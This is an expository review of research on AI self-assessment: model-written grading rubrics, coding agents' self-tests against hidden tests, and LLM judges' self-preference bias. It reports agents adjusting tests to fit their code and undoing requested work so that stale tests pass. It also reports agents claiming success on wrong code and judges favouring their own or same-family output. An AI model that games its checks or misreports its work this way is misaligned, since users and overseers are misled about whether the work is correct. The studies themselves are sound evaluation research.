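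Broad criteria are easy to agree on but may not separate good answers from bad ones. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had models grade medical answers against human-written criteria at several levels of detail. The models often marked the broader criteria as met for both good and bad answers, which produced many ties. As the calculation with Bayes' rule showed, a tick is no evidence that an answer is good if bad answers are just as likely to receive it.

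Siro and colleagues had each model score the texts twice, once with no examples and once with a few scored examples in the prompt. A high correlation between the two sets of scores means the model ranked the texts in a similar order both times. For each dataset, the table gives the range of this correlation across the five models. The last column shows how well the scores without examples agreed with people's scores.

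| Texts | Two runs, model's own criteria | Two runs, human criteria | Model and people, human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.57 to 0.89 | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Answers to requests | 0.62 to 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| News summaries | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.25 to 0.71 | 0.24 to 0.76 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

The models scored fairly consistently when using their own criteria, except on biomedical text, where the results varied widely. Their agreement with people was high for dialogue but much lower for summaries, where a grader has to check facts. The gap between consistency and agreement with people was clearest for GPT-4o. When it used human criteria on the biomedical summaries, its two sets of scores correlated at 0.73 with each other, but at only 0.14 and 0.30 with people's scores.

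A grader is consistent if it gives similar scores when it repeats the task, and its scores are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. A grader that scored every summary only by length would be perfectly consistent, but its scores would not measure accuracy.

Siro and colleagues did not report how scores under the models' own criteria compared with human scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-written criteria are more or less valid than human ones. It does show that models may not apply a criterion consistently just because it has a familiar name. When other models applied GPT-4o's criterion for coherence to dialogue, the correlations between models were 0.72 to 0.80. When they applied its accuracy criterion to biomedical summaries, the correlations were −0.15 to 0.20. The models ranked the summaries very differently despite using the same definition of accuracy,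 so whether a summary is marked "accurate" may depend heavily on which model judges it.

### Do newer models write better criteria?

The models in GER-Eval are old by late-2026 standards, and most of those in RubricBench have successors. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports later results on RubricBench, where GPT-5.4 reached 60.3% accuracy using its own rubrics. Another judge scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones, although the paper's method for repairing rubrics closed nearly all of that gap. Accuracy with human rubrics also varies. In *From Cases to Criteria* (2026), a judge using them was right on only 75.1% of 230 pairs from the same benchmark.

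Skalnes and colleagues ran a more recent test that is closer to self-assessment. They took GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 medical questions from HealthBench and had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each write a rubric for every question. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its answers to meet every criterion in a model's rubric, changing as little as possible. A different model graded the edited answers against the doctors' criteria.

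Editing answers to satisfy the model-written rubrics barely improved them by the doctors' standards. With Claude Opus 5's rubrics, the edited answers met a net 11% of the doctors' criteria that the originals had missed. The other two models' rubrics produced no statistically significant gain. But when GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every model-written criterion, the edited answers also failed 55% to 70% of the doctors' criteria that the originals had met. The model-written criteria helped detect badly damaged answers but did little to show what a decent answer lacked.

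A model that revises its work until it passes its own checklist may therefore still leave out most of what an expert would have wanted. But answers edited to meet all the doctors' criteria also scored little better on the model-written rubrics, so the result doesn't prove that the doctors' lists were better. Each list may contain useful requirements that the other lacks.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating and refining rubrics, notes that as models improve, the flaws in their answers will become subtler. It recommends that human experts always review the rubrics.

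### How far the results apply to self-assessment

RubricBench's accuracy figures would probably be higher on ordinary requests, since its pairs are deliberately hard. A judge that is right on 60% of misleading pairs may do much better when the worse answer also looks worse. Still, the manager most needs her model's checklist to work when a wrong answer looks right, and the hard pairs represent those cases.

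Some of the advantage of human rubrics may arise because people also chose the benchmark's preferred answers, and they may share assumptions with the rubric writers that the models don't. In the savings case, some users might prefer an answer that assumes 3% and says so to one that only asks a question. The experts wrote the rubrics without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred one. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove shared ideas about what a good answer is.

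Good criteria also didn't prevent every grading error. With human rubrics, the best judge was wrong on about 15% of the pairs and the worst on about 27%. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't in the rubric.

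These RubricBench accuracy figures measure how often a judge picks the better of two answers, so none of them is a false-pass rate. The manager's model, however, sees only its own report and decides whether it passes. A checklist might help a judge pick the better of two answers and still pass both when both deserve to fail.

The judges in RubricBench and GER-Eval graded answers that other systems had written. When a model grades its own answer, the misunderstanding that caused an error can also keep the model from writing a criterion that would catch it. Neither study measures how much worse self-written criteria perform in that case.

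### People change their criteria too

People also develop some of their criteria after the work begins. Siro and colleagues describe EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues built in 2024 to let people and a language model develop evaluation criteria together. Shankar and colleagues found that people's criteria often emerged as they looked at model outputs, and called this "criteria drift". The manager might read her van report, see that it recommends a five-year lease, and only then realise that it should say what happens if the firm closes a depot. Her original instructions would have been incomplete even if the model had followed them perfectly.

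Criteria drift makes it unfair to blame a model for every requirement missing from a list it wrote in advance. It also suggests that a model might write better criteria after seeing some answers. When Siro and colleagues showed models examples of good and bad outputs, the share of Llama's criteria that matched human ones rose from 73% to 94%, but GPT-4o's share fell from 86% to 68%.

Changing the criteria after seeing the answer carries another risk when the same model wrote both. The manager adds an item about closing a depot because she noticed something the report lacks. A model that revises its checklist after writing the report could do the same, but it could also replace a demanding item with one the report already meets. The revised list would be easier to pass, and the manager couldn't tell unless she had kept the original.

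## How often is work wrong when it passes the agent's own tests?

Software provides the clearest measurements because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the correct output. A coding agent writes the program and its tests and decides when to stop. Researchers can then run tests the agent hasn't seen and count how often programs that passed the agent's own tests are wrong.

Unlike the model that wrote the van report, the agent receives a specification that lists what the program must do, so it only has to turn those requirements into tests rather than decide for itself what good work is.

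### Passing and failing self-tests

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks drawn from the histories of real software projects. In each task, the agent builds one feature in two to ten stages, and the tasks have 263 stages in total. In one task, the agent adds a command that starts a job, then a command that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for files as input. At each later stage, the agent continues from its own earlier code. It can write and run any tests, but it never learns the results of the hidden tests.

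The agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test they had written themselves. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a passing self-test justified only about two percentage points of extra confidence. Of the stages that ended with a failing self-test, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests.

These figures give the false-pass rate. The ten agents attempted 2,630 stages in total, and 1,304 failed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The agent's last self-test had passed in about 70% of the failed stages and about 77% of the successful ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, where 1 would mean that a pass carries no information.

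Difficulty could distort this comparison, since a hard stage may cause more failures on both sets of tests. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at 161 cases in which some agents ended a stage on a passing self-test and others ended the same stage on a failing one. The hidden pass rate averaged 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. This gap may still partly reflect differences between the agents, because stronger agents may be better at getting their own tests to pass.

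The result of the previous stage predicted success far better than a passing self-test did. Agents succeeded 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed the hidden tests, and 22.6% of the time after one that failed. A passing self-test raised those rates only to 71.3% and 24.5%. The agents couldn't use the previous stage's result because they didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

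Three language models labelled what an agent had noticed. The study's first author checked a sample of 60 cases without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 56, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 94.9%.

Agents also tended to blame failing tests on unrelated or older problems, and did so in 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test. An agent can check that explanation by running the same test on the code it started from, but agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of the explanations were probably right, since nearly half of the stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

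### A test can cover a requirement and still be wrong

Suppose the van manager asks an agent for a program that calculates lease charges. The specification states that the leasing company charges a full month for any part of a month, so a 40-day lease costs two months' rent. The agent misreads this and writes a program that counts only complete months. It then writes a test for a 40-day lease, with one month's rent as the expected result. The program passes the test, but both are wrong. In the earlier formula, this is an error that no criterion covers, even though a test exists for the requirement.

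Wang and colleagues found that the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification in 68.4% of stages. Those stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some criteria. A 12-point gap remained when the researchers compared agents on the same stage. Wider coverage is therefore associated with better work, but 45% of the stages with full coverage still failed the hidden tests.

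Most of those failures, 62%, came after an earlier failed stage that the agent hadn't noticed. Tests of the new requirements may not reveal broken code underneath. But in 239 stages, the previous stage had not failed, the checks exercised every criterion, and the last self-test passed, yet the new behaviour was still wrong. In 54.4% of these, the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification. In another 24.3%, it had missed a case or implemented only part of the requirement.

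A hidden test could also be unfair if it required something the agent had no way to know. The first author examined 60 of these stages and looked at the first expected result that the program failed to produce. The specifications stated it in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14. He judged that the agents had the information they needed in every case.

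### Twenty requests in a row

Agents' results on their own tests are also only weakly related to their results on hidden tests when the work is easier. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models as coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from 140 Python projects. Each request opens a new conversation, so the agent sees the code it wrote earlier but doesn't remember writing it. The typical request changes 73 lines of code, compared with 426 for the typical FeatureArc stage.

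The agents submitted 55,487 pieces of work, and 8.6% failed the hidden tests. When the agent had a passing test run before submitting, 8.3% failed. A passing run therefore justified raising confidence in the work from 91.4% to 91.7%. The table compares these results with those from FeatureArc, using shares calculated from the published figures.

| | FeatureArc | BOBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is right, before looking at self-tests | 50.4% | 91.4% |
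| Right work that passed the agent's tests | about 77% | about 61% |
| Wrong work that passed the agent's tests | about 70% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | about 1.1 | about 1.04 |
| Confidence a pass justifies | 52.7% | 91.7% |

A user could reasonably be confident in any one submission from the second set of agents, but only because those agents were usually right on these requests, and the passing tests gave almost no further reason for confidence.

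Small failure rates also add up. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. A chain counts as completed if the final code passes every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (66.7%) and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest (39.2%). Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

Mistakes also made later mistakes more likely. Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from code with an unnoticed error and from the developers' own code. The models failed 9 to 19 points more often on the broken code, although the uncertainty range for one of them, Claude Fable 5, includes no difference. But when all the earlier work had passed the hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code.

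The hidden tests are a less reliable measure of correctness here than in FeatureArc. Models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests, and a later review by a language model attributed 795 of the 4,787 recorded failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If the review is right, about one in six recorded failures was not the result of an agent's mistake. The true failure rate would then be lower, and a passing self-test could be better evidence of correct work than these results suggest.

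### Testing the tests on right and wrong code

An agent normally runs its tests, changes the code or the tests, and runs them again until they pass. As with the revised reports discussed earlier, the final pass is only weak evidence that the work is correct, even if the first run was informative. To find out whether the tests can distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, someone has to run them on programs whose correctness is already known.

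Cuadron and Gupta did this with four models. For one request per project, each model wrote sets of tests from the specification alone. The researchers ran the tests on the developers' correct program and, if the same model had produced a wrong program for that request, on that program too. Good tests would score near 100% in both middle columns below. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Tests written by | Passed correct human code | Failed wrong code | Projects with wrong code |
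|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% (47.9 to 63.7) | 13.0% (1.0 to 28.9) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% (28.7 to 42.5) | 68.5% (42.5 to 92.7) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% (23.4 to 37.0) | 50.8% (23.3 to 78.3) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% (35.0 to 49.6) | 83.5% (67.0 to 97.5) | 20 |

The tests often rejected correct code, which happens when an expected result is wrong or a test requires a detail the specification leaves open. Some of these rejections may also come from the 11% to 24% of test sets that didn't run. The models differed more on wrong code, with Fable 5's tests accepting most of it and GLM-5.2's rejecting most of it.

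The likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct code that passed divided by the share of wrong code that passed, is about 0.6 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 1.1 for Kimi K3 and 2.6 for GLM-5.2. If a program had a 70% chance of being right, a pass would change that chance to between 59% and 86%, depending on the model. These ratios are too rough to rely on because the figures for wrong code come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. The model had already made a mistake in each of those projects, so their requests may be harder than the rest. A ratio below 1 would mean that wrong code passes more often than correct code, and these samples are too small to establish that.

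Models didn't do much better when they reviewed finished code and could test it afresh. In another experiment, ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs, half of them correct and half wrong, and could write and run tests before judging each one. Their judgments were right 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 94.8% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, accepted fewer of the wrong programs but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

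Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer. It accepted 92% of the correct programs and 77% of the wrong ones, so its approval would raise confidence that a program is correct from 50% to about 54%. It accepted 91% of the wrong programs that it had written itself.

These reviewers had harder programs to check than a user normally would. An agent had already submitted each wrong program as finished, so it had probably fixed any mistakes that testing easily reveals. The 53% measures how well models find the errors that remain, and they would probably do better on first drafts.

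### What the agents' checks missed

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined why wrong work goes undetected. Their 17 tasks involve finite element analysis, a method for calculating how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Six models, each using two sets of tools, worked as agents that could run and revise their code. The researchers compared the submitted programs' outputs with those of reference programs.

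One set of tools accepted a submission only if the agent's last run had finished without an error. Of the 501 programs submitted under that rule, 146 (29%) were wrong.

Language-model judges sorted the 249 wrong submissions across both sets of tools into six categories of failed self-verification, and a submission could belong to more than one.

- Inadequate coverage, in 73.1% of the wrong submissions, means that the tests left out relevant cases or used unsuitable settings.
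- Generic consistency checks, in 70.3%, confirm a property that many wrong programs also have. For example, the forces in a calculated structure can balance even when the program uses the wrong rule for how the material stretches.
- Non-independent verification, in 28.5%, means that the tests share an error with the program, as in the example of the 40-day lease.
- Ineffective assertions are comparisons too weak to expose the error.
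- Test accommodation is adjusting the tests to fit what the program does.
- Unverified modification is changing the program after the last test and submitting it without testing it again.

A shared error was therefore much less common than thin or generic testing. FeatureArc attributes more to wrong logic and misreadings, but its 239 stages are all ones where the tests exercised every criterion, which rules out most failures of coverage. The two results are compatible because many agents test too little, and many of those that test every requirement have misunderstood one.

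These shares come only from wrong submissions. Correct submissions may have had thin tests just as often, in which case thin tests would not suggest that a submission is wrong. The judges also knew that each submission was wrong and could see the reference program, which makes gaps in the tests easier to spot. All three judges chose the same categories in 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

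Writing tests is also a different skill from writing programs, so a user can't assume that an agent good enough to write a program is good enough to check it. In a separate experiment, Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write programs in some trials and tests in others, without letting them run code. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected programs with known faults. Claude Fable 5.1 did best at programming, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 54.1% of programs were correct and 74.3% of tests succeeded.

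### Testing still improves the work

None of this means that agents should stop testing, because a test that fails early can lead the agent to fix a mistake.

In the finite element study, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a correct program in 32.9% of trials when it had to answer in one go, and in 65.9% when it could run and revise its code with the simpler of two sets of tools. Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, the simpler tools raised the number of successful trials in 41 and lowered it in 12. The more elaborate tools raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18, partly because agents ran out of budget. Running code reveals crashes and implausible outputs as well as failed tests, so these gains can't be attributed to self-written tests alone.

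An agent can also run a project's existing tests, which developers wrote independently of the agent's reading of the request. In a sample of 300 wrong and 300 correct submissions by five models, Cuadron and Gupta found no sign that passing these tests is stronger evidence of correct work than passing the agent's own. The agents had run the project's tests before 85% of the wrong submissions and 80% of the correct ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Agents may run the full set of tests more often when a request is hard, which could hide a benefit. Existing tests also can't cover behaviour that nobody had requested when the developers wrote them.

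Existing tests can be out of date. In one chain of requests, an early request told Claude Fable 5 to write the name of a data item without a colon after it, and it did. Two requests later, in a new conversation, it ran the project's tests and found two that still required the colon. It confirmed that they had failed before its latest change, then undid the earlier work by adding the colon back so that they would pass.

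Up-to-date tests do seem to help. In another comparison, the researchers let the agents see the developers' tests for earlier requests, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded at the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. Those tests help agents avoid breaking earlier work, but they also reveal names and conventions that the next request relies on, so the improvement isn't due to better checking alone.

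### What a report of success is worth

After undoing its earlier work, Fable 5 correctly reported that all 87 tests passed, but the code was wrong. A true report can therefore mislead a reader who takes "all tests pass" to mean "the program does what I asked".

In the sample of 600 submissions, agents claimed success in their closing messages before 79.3% of the wrong submissions and 69.7% of the correct ones. Submissions with such a claim were therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than those without one. Most of that gap comes from Fable 5, which often leaves out a closing message, and without that model the difference could be chance. The safer reading is that a claim of success didn't help the user tell whether the work was right.

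Agents also submitted some work despite a visible warning. In at least 43 of the 300 wrong submissions, the agent's own test output had named a test that the submission later failed in the hidden check, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. The agent either didn't act on the result or judged the failure irrelevant, as the agents in FeatureArc usually did.

In one example, GPT-5.6 reached such a judgment by misreading the project's history. Its task was to let three Python commands work in combination, and an earlier request had required two of them to work alone. The agent saw that the latest change had introduced the commands and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. But that change was its own work on the earlier request. It redesigned the commands, tested them only in combination, and reported that implementation and validation were complete.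 Two hidden tests from the earlier request then failed, and they kept failing for the rest of the chain.

### Telling the agent that its work is wrong

If agents fail mainly because they don't notice their mistakes, telling them that a mistake exists should help, even without saying what it is. Cuadron and Gupta tested this on the same 280 chains. Whenever the agent's code failed a hidden test after any of the first nineteen requests, they sent the agent the specification again, told it that outside verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%.

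The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test by 3 to 9 points, perhaps because the agent had to fix code it no longer remembered writing.

Opening a new conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't reduce failures on the next request, so the message itself made the difference. A message that named the failing tests helped more than the bare one. In a version of the experiment where the agent kept its conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its mistakes when the message named the tests and 30% when it didn't. Kimi K3's figures were almost the same.

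The agents could correct a sizeable share of their mistakes, but did so only after someone told them to look. Most mistakes remained even after a correct warning, so failing to notice them isn't the only problem. The warnings came from hidden tests, which ordinary users don't have. A user who tries the finished program can give a similar warning, but only about mistakes that show up in use.

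## Do language-model judges favour their own output?

Cuadron and Gupta had models review finished programs and found that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted wrong programs more often if it had written them itself. This may be favouritism, but its mistakes may also have been harder to find than other models' mistakes, because Opus 5.5 was the most successful coding agent in the study.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than output of the same quality from others. Suppose the van manager gives her model its own report and one by another model, and it picks its own. If its report is better, the choice is correct and shows no bias. If its report is worse, but the model would have made the same mistake whoever had written it, the choice shows poor judgement rather than bias. Evidence of bias has to rule out both explanations.

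### Separating bias from quality

Zheng and colleagues introduced the idea of language models as judges in 2023, according to Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Zheng's team found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but warned that judges may favour their own answers, which they called self-enhancement bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined the bias more strictly, as a model rating its own text above other texts that people consider equally good. The paper also linked the bias to models' ability to recognise their own writing.

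Asking people about every text is expensive, so researchers mostly separate bias from quality in three other ways. On tasks with verifiable answers, they look at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. On open-ended tasks, they compare the judge's ratings with those of a panel of other models. They can also measure features of a text that may reflect its quality, such as length and vocabulary, and estimate statistically which text the judge would prefer if those features were equal. Some studies combine these methods, as *Play Favorites* (2025) does by using other judges' ratings in a statistical model.

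Each method has a weakness. Verifiable tasks leave out work like the van report, a panel can share the judge's tastes, and a statistical model can adjust only for features that someone has measured.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, all with verifiable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without seeing the models' names or any written criteria. To see whether a model's preference for its own answer was deserved, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

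More accurate models voted for their own answers more often, and those votes were usually correct. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's answer was right in 97% of the cases where it voted for itself. On the other tasks, the two strongest models were right in 81% to 89% of such cases. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions.

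An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a judge's own answer is the right one in 960 of 1,000 pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 940 of those pairs and in 34 of the other 40. Then 940 of the 974 picks for its own answer, or 96.5%, are correct, but it also picks its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. Such a judge could rank models quite fairly and still be almost useless for catching its own mistakes, which is what the manager needs it to do.

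Stronger models tended to favour their own wrong answers more often than weaker ones did, especially in mathematics. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The result also fits the earlier point about shared misunderstandings, since a model that has solved a problem wrongly has reason to think the correct solution is wrong.

### Open-ended answers

Many tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with those of a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It used 500 examples each of general user requests, translations from German and questions that invite common misconceptions. Two models responded to every example, and each then compared the two answers. A judge's bias was the share of comparisons it awarded to its own answers minus the share the panel awarded to them.

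Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of cases, but the panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen underrated itself by about two points. Without the panel as a reference, Qwen would appear slightly biased towards its own answers, because the Llama model preferred them in only 50.0% of cases.

Small models overrated themselves far more than larger ones. The gap was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Training a model to reason at length made no consistent difference. Two such models, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, had gaps of 4.8 and 0.6 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version.

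The smallest of these gaps are too small to rely on. When people judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the panel on 74, and the panel's overall result differed from theirs by three points. An error of that size in the panel's result could create or hide a gap of two or three points, but it can't explain a gap of 41.7 points.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models, while Chen, Wei and colleagues found more undeserved preference in stronger ones. The two studies measured different things. A strong model makes few mistakes, so its overall gap can stay small even if it votes for most of its wrong answers. In the invented example, the judge votes for 85% of its own wrong answers, but its gap is only 1.4 points because it votes for itself in 974 pairs and deserves to win 960.

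The direction of the bias also varies. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge answers to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and compared each judge's rating of itself with the average rating it received from the others. The self-ratings ranged from 38% below that average, for GPT-4o, to 90% above it, for GLM-4-Flash. On the researchers' own set of requests, the range was narrower, from 21% below to 56% above. They acknowledge that a panel's average is a flawed standard, because if most judges prefer long answers, long answers will get higher averages.

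*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform pattern in medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answers. Because the measure is the gap between those two ranks, a judge isn't counted as biased for preferring its own answer when others also rank it highly. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding names does little to prevent it.

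### Self-preference on a rubric

Yes-or-no criteria should leave less room for subjective judgement, and Pombal and colleagues tested whether they stop models from favouring their own output. Twelve models answered the requests in IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, then each graded all twelve sets of answers, including its own, against the benchmarks' criteria.

Pombal and colleagues' main measure is a ratio:

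ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A failure is a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and unrelated models are models from other families. The numerator of the ratio corresponds to *l*, the share of covered errors that the grader wrongly passes, in the earlier formula for the false-pass rate.

Suppose the manager's model fails 50 criteria across many reports but wrongly marks 15 of them as met, or 30%. When it grades two unrelated models, it wrongly marks as met 20 of the 100 criteria that one failed, or 20%, and 4 of the 40 that the other failed, or 10%. The average of these two rates is 15%, so the ratio is 30/15, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model makes this error at the same rate for its own work as for the unrelated models' work, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it makes the error less often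 for its own.

On IFEval, which uses simple criteria such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but no ratio exceeded 1.5. Only Qwen3-235B's ratio (1.30) and Gemma 3 27B's (1.08) were statistically distinguishable from 1, so there was little clear evidence of bias for most judges.

LiveCodeBench is harder because the judge has to work out from a program's code whether it would pass each hidden test. Ten of the twelve ratios there were above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20, with a 95% interval of 16.6 to 24.6. The table gives the rates behind some of the ratios.

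| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | LiveCodeBench | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | LiveCodeBench | 79.2% (2,300 of 2,905) | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | LiveCodeBench | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | IFEval | 21.9% (7 of 32) | 14.9% | 1.5 |
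| Gemma 3 4B | IFEval | 98.6% (141 of 143) | 95.8% | 1.0 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so large mainly because it wrongly passed only 1.9% of the failures in other models' programs. It also failed few tests itself, so the ratio is based on only 128 mistaken passes. Llama 4 Scout wrongly passed 2,300 of its own failures, but it was nearly as lenient with other models. Gemma 3 4B's ratio on IFEval shows almost no bias, but the model ticked nearly every criterion that any model had failed, so its ticks were little evidence that a criterion had been met.

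The ratio therefore measures partiality, but someone who relies on a self-check needs to know how often the judge passes its own failed work. A pass from GPT-5 on a single hidden test could multiply the odds by at most 1 divided by the false-pass rate, the limit given earlier. That limit was about 53 when an unrelated model had written the program, but only 2.6 when GPT-5 had written it.

### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to see?

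GPT-5 solved most of the problems, so the tests it failed may have involved subtler faults. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs according to how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's failures were concentrated among the programs that judges found hard to grade. When the researchers compared programs within the same group, GPT-5's ratio fell to between about 7 and 15, and to zero in the easiest group where it had any failures.

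They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 wrongly judged its own failed programs correct 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's. The comparison is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle. Still, difficulty seems to explain only part of GPT-5's ratio.

GPT-5 was also lenient towards GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, whose failures it passed about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. A second model from the same developer may therefore be a poor substitute for an outside check.

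### Scores on medical answers

On HealthBench, with the majority vote of five judges as the reference, GPT-5 passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those of unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. Five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1, meaning they passed a smaller share of their own failures than of unrelated models' failures. The clearest case was Llama 4 Maverick, at 17.0% and 24.1%.

The reference panel of five judges included one from each family, so it could share some of a judge's leniency towards its own family. When the researchers left out the panel member from the judge's family, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so the original ratios for these two were probably too low.

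These errors can change a model's score. Pombal and colleagues subtracted the panel's score for a model from a judge's score for it, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all twelve models to remove general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points and GPT-5 by between 4 and 5, while Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by about 2. Only 2.5 points separated GPT-oss-120B from Qwen3-235B in the panel's scores, so a shift of 4 points could reverse the order of two close models.

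But not all of the 11 points are evidence of favouritism. Six other judges, including four from other families, also overrated Gemma 3 4B's answers, by 3 to 5 points, so something about those answers seems to raise judges' scores in general.

Judges were also especially likely to overrate their own answers on requests about communication, emergency referrals and global health, although the estimates for these topics are imprecise. The odds of judges overrating their own answers rose by about a further 8% on negative criteria, which describe faults an answer should avoid.

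### Changing the format or adding judges

Pombal and colleagues also compared rubrics with direct scoring and pairwise comparison on IFEval, giving the judges the same information about the criteria each time. Judges showed significantly less self-preference when grading by rubric than in pairwise comparison, but they still showed some. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* concludes that rubric design doesn't effectively control self-preference, because removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias in its experiment. The two results are compatible, since splitting a judgment into separate yes-or-no answers may help even if adding written criteria to a ranking does not.

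Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest model in each of five families and took the majority vote on each criterion. The table shows each member's LiveCodeBench ratio when it graded alone and the panel's ratio for that member's work.

| Whose work | Graded by its author | Graded by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
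| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The panel reduced the ratio for four of the five models, and Qwen3-235B's small increase could be due to chance. On IFEval, none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. On LiveCodeBench, the panel was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, although GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. Each time the panel wrongly passed a test, at least two judges other than GPT-5 must have voted to pass it. Pombal and colleagues found that judges agreed more than chance would predict even on criteria that every model had failed, where judges could agree on a pass only by making the same mistake.

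### AI screening of résumés

The bias matters outside benchmarks if the same model helps people write and helps others choose between those people. Xu and colleagues studied this in hiring with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into wide use. For each résumé, a model wrote a new opening summary from the candidate's education, skills and work history, keeping to the usual length of the human summaries. A judge model then saw only the original and new summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger one. Both described the same candidate, so any preference had to come from the text.

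Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than the human ones. Xu and colleagues report bias as the difference between the two shares, so a bias of 82% means that the judge would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The bias of the eight models ranged from 26% to 98%.

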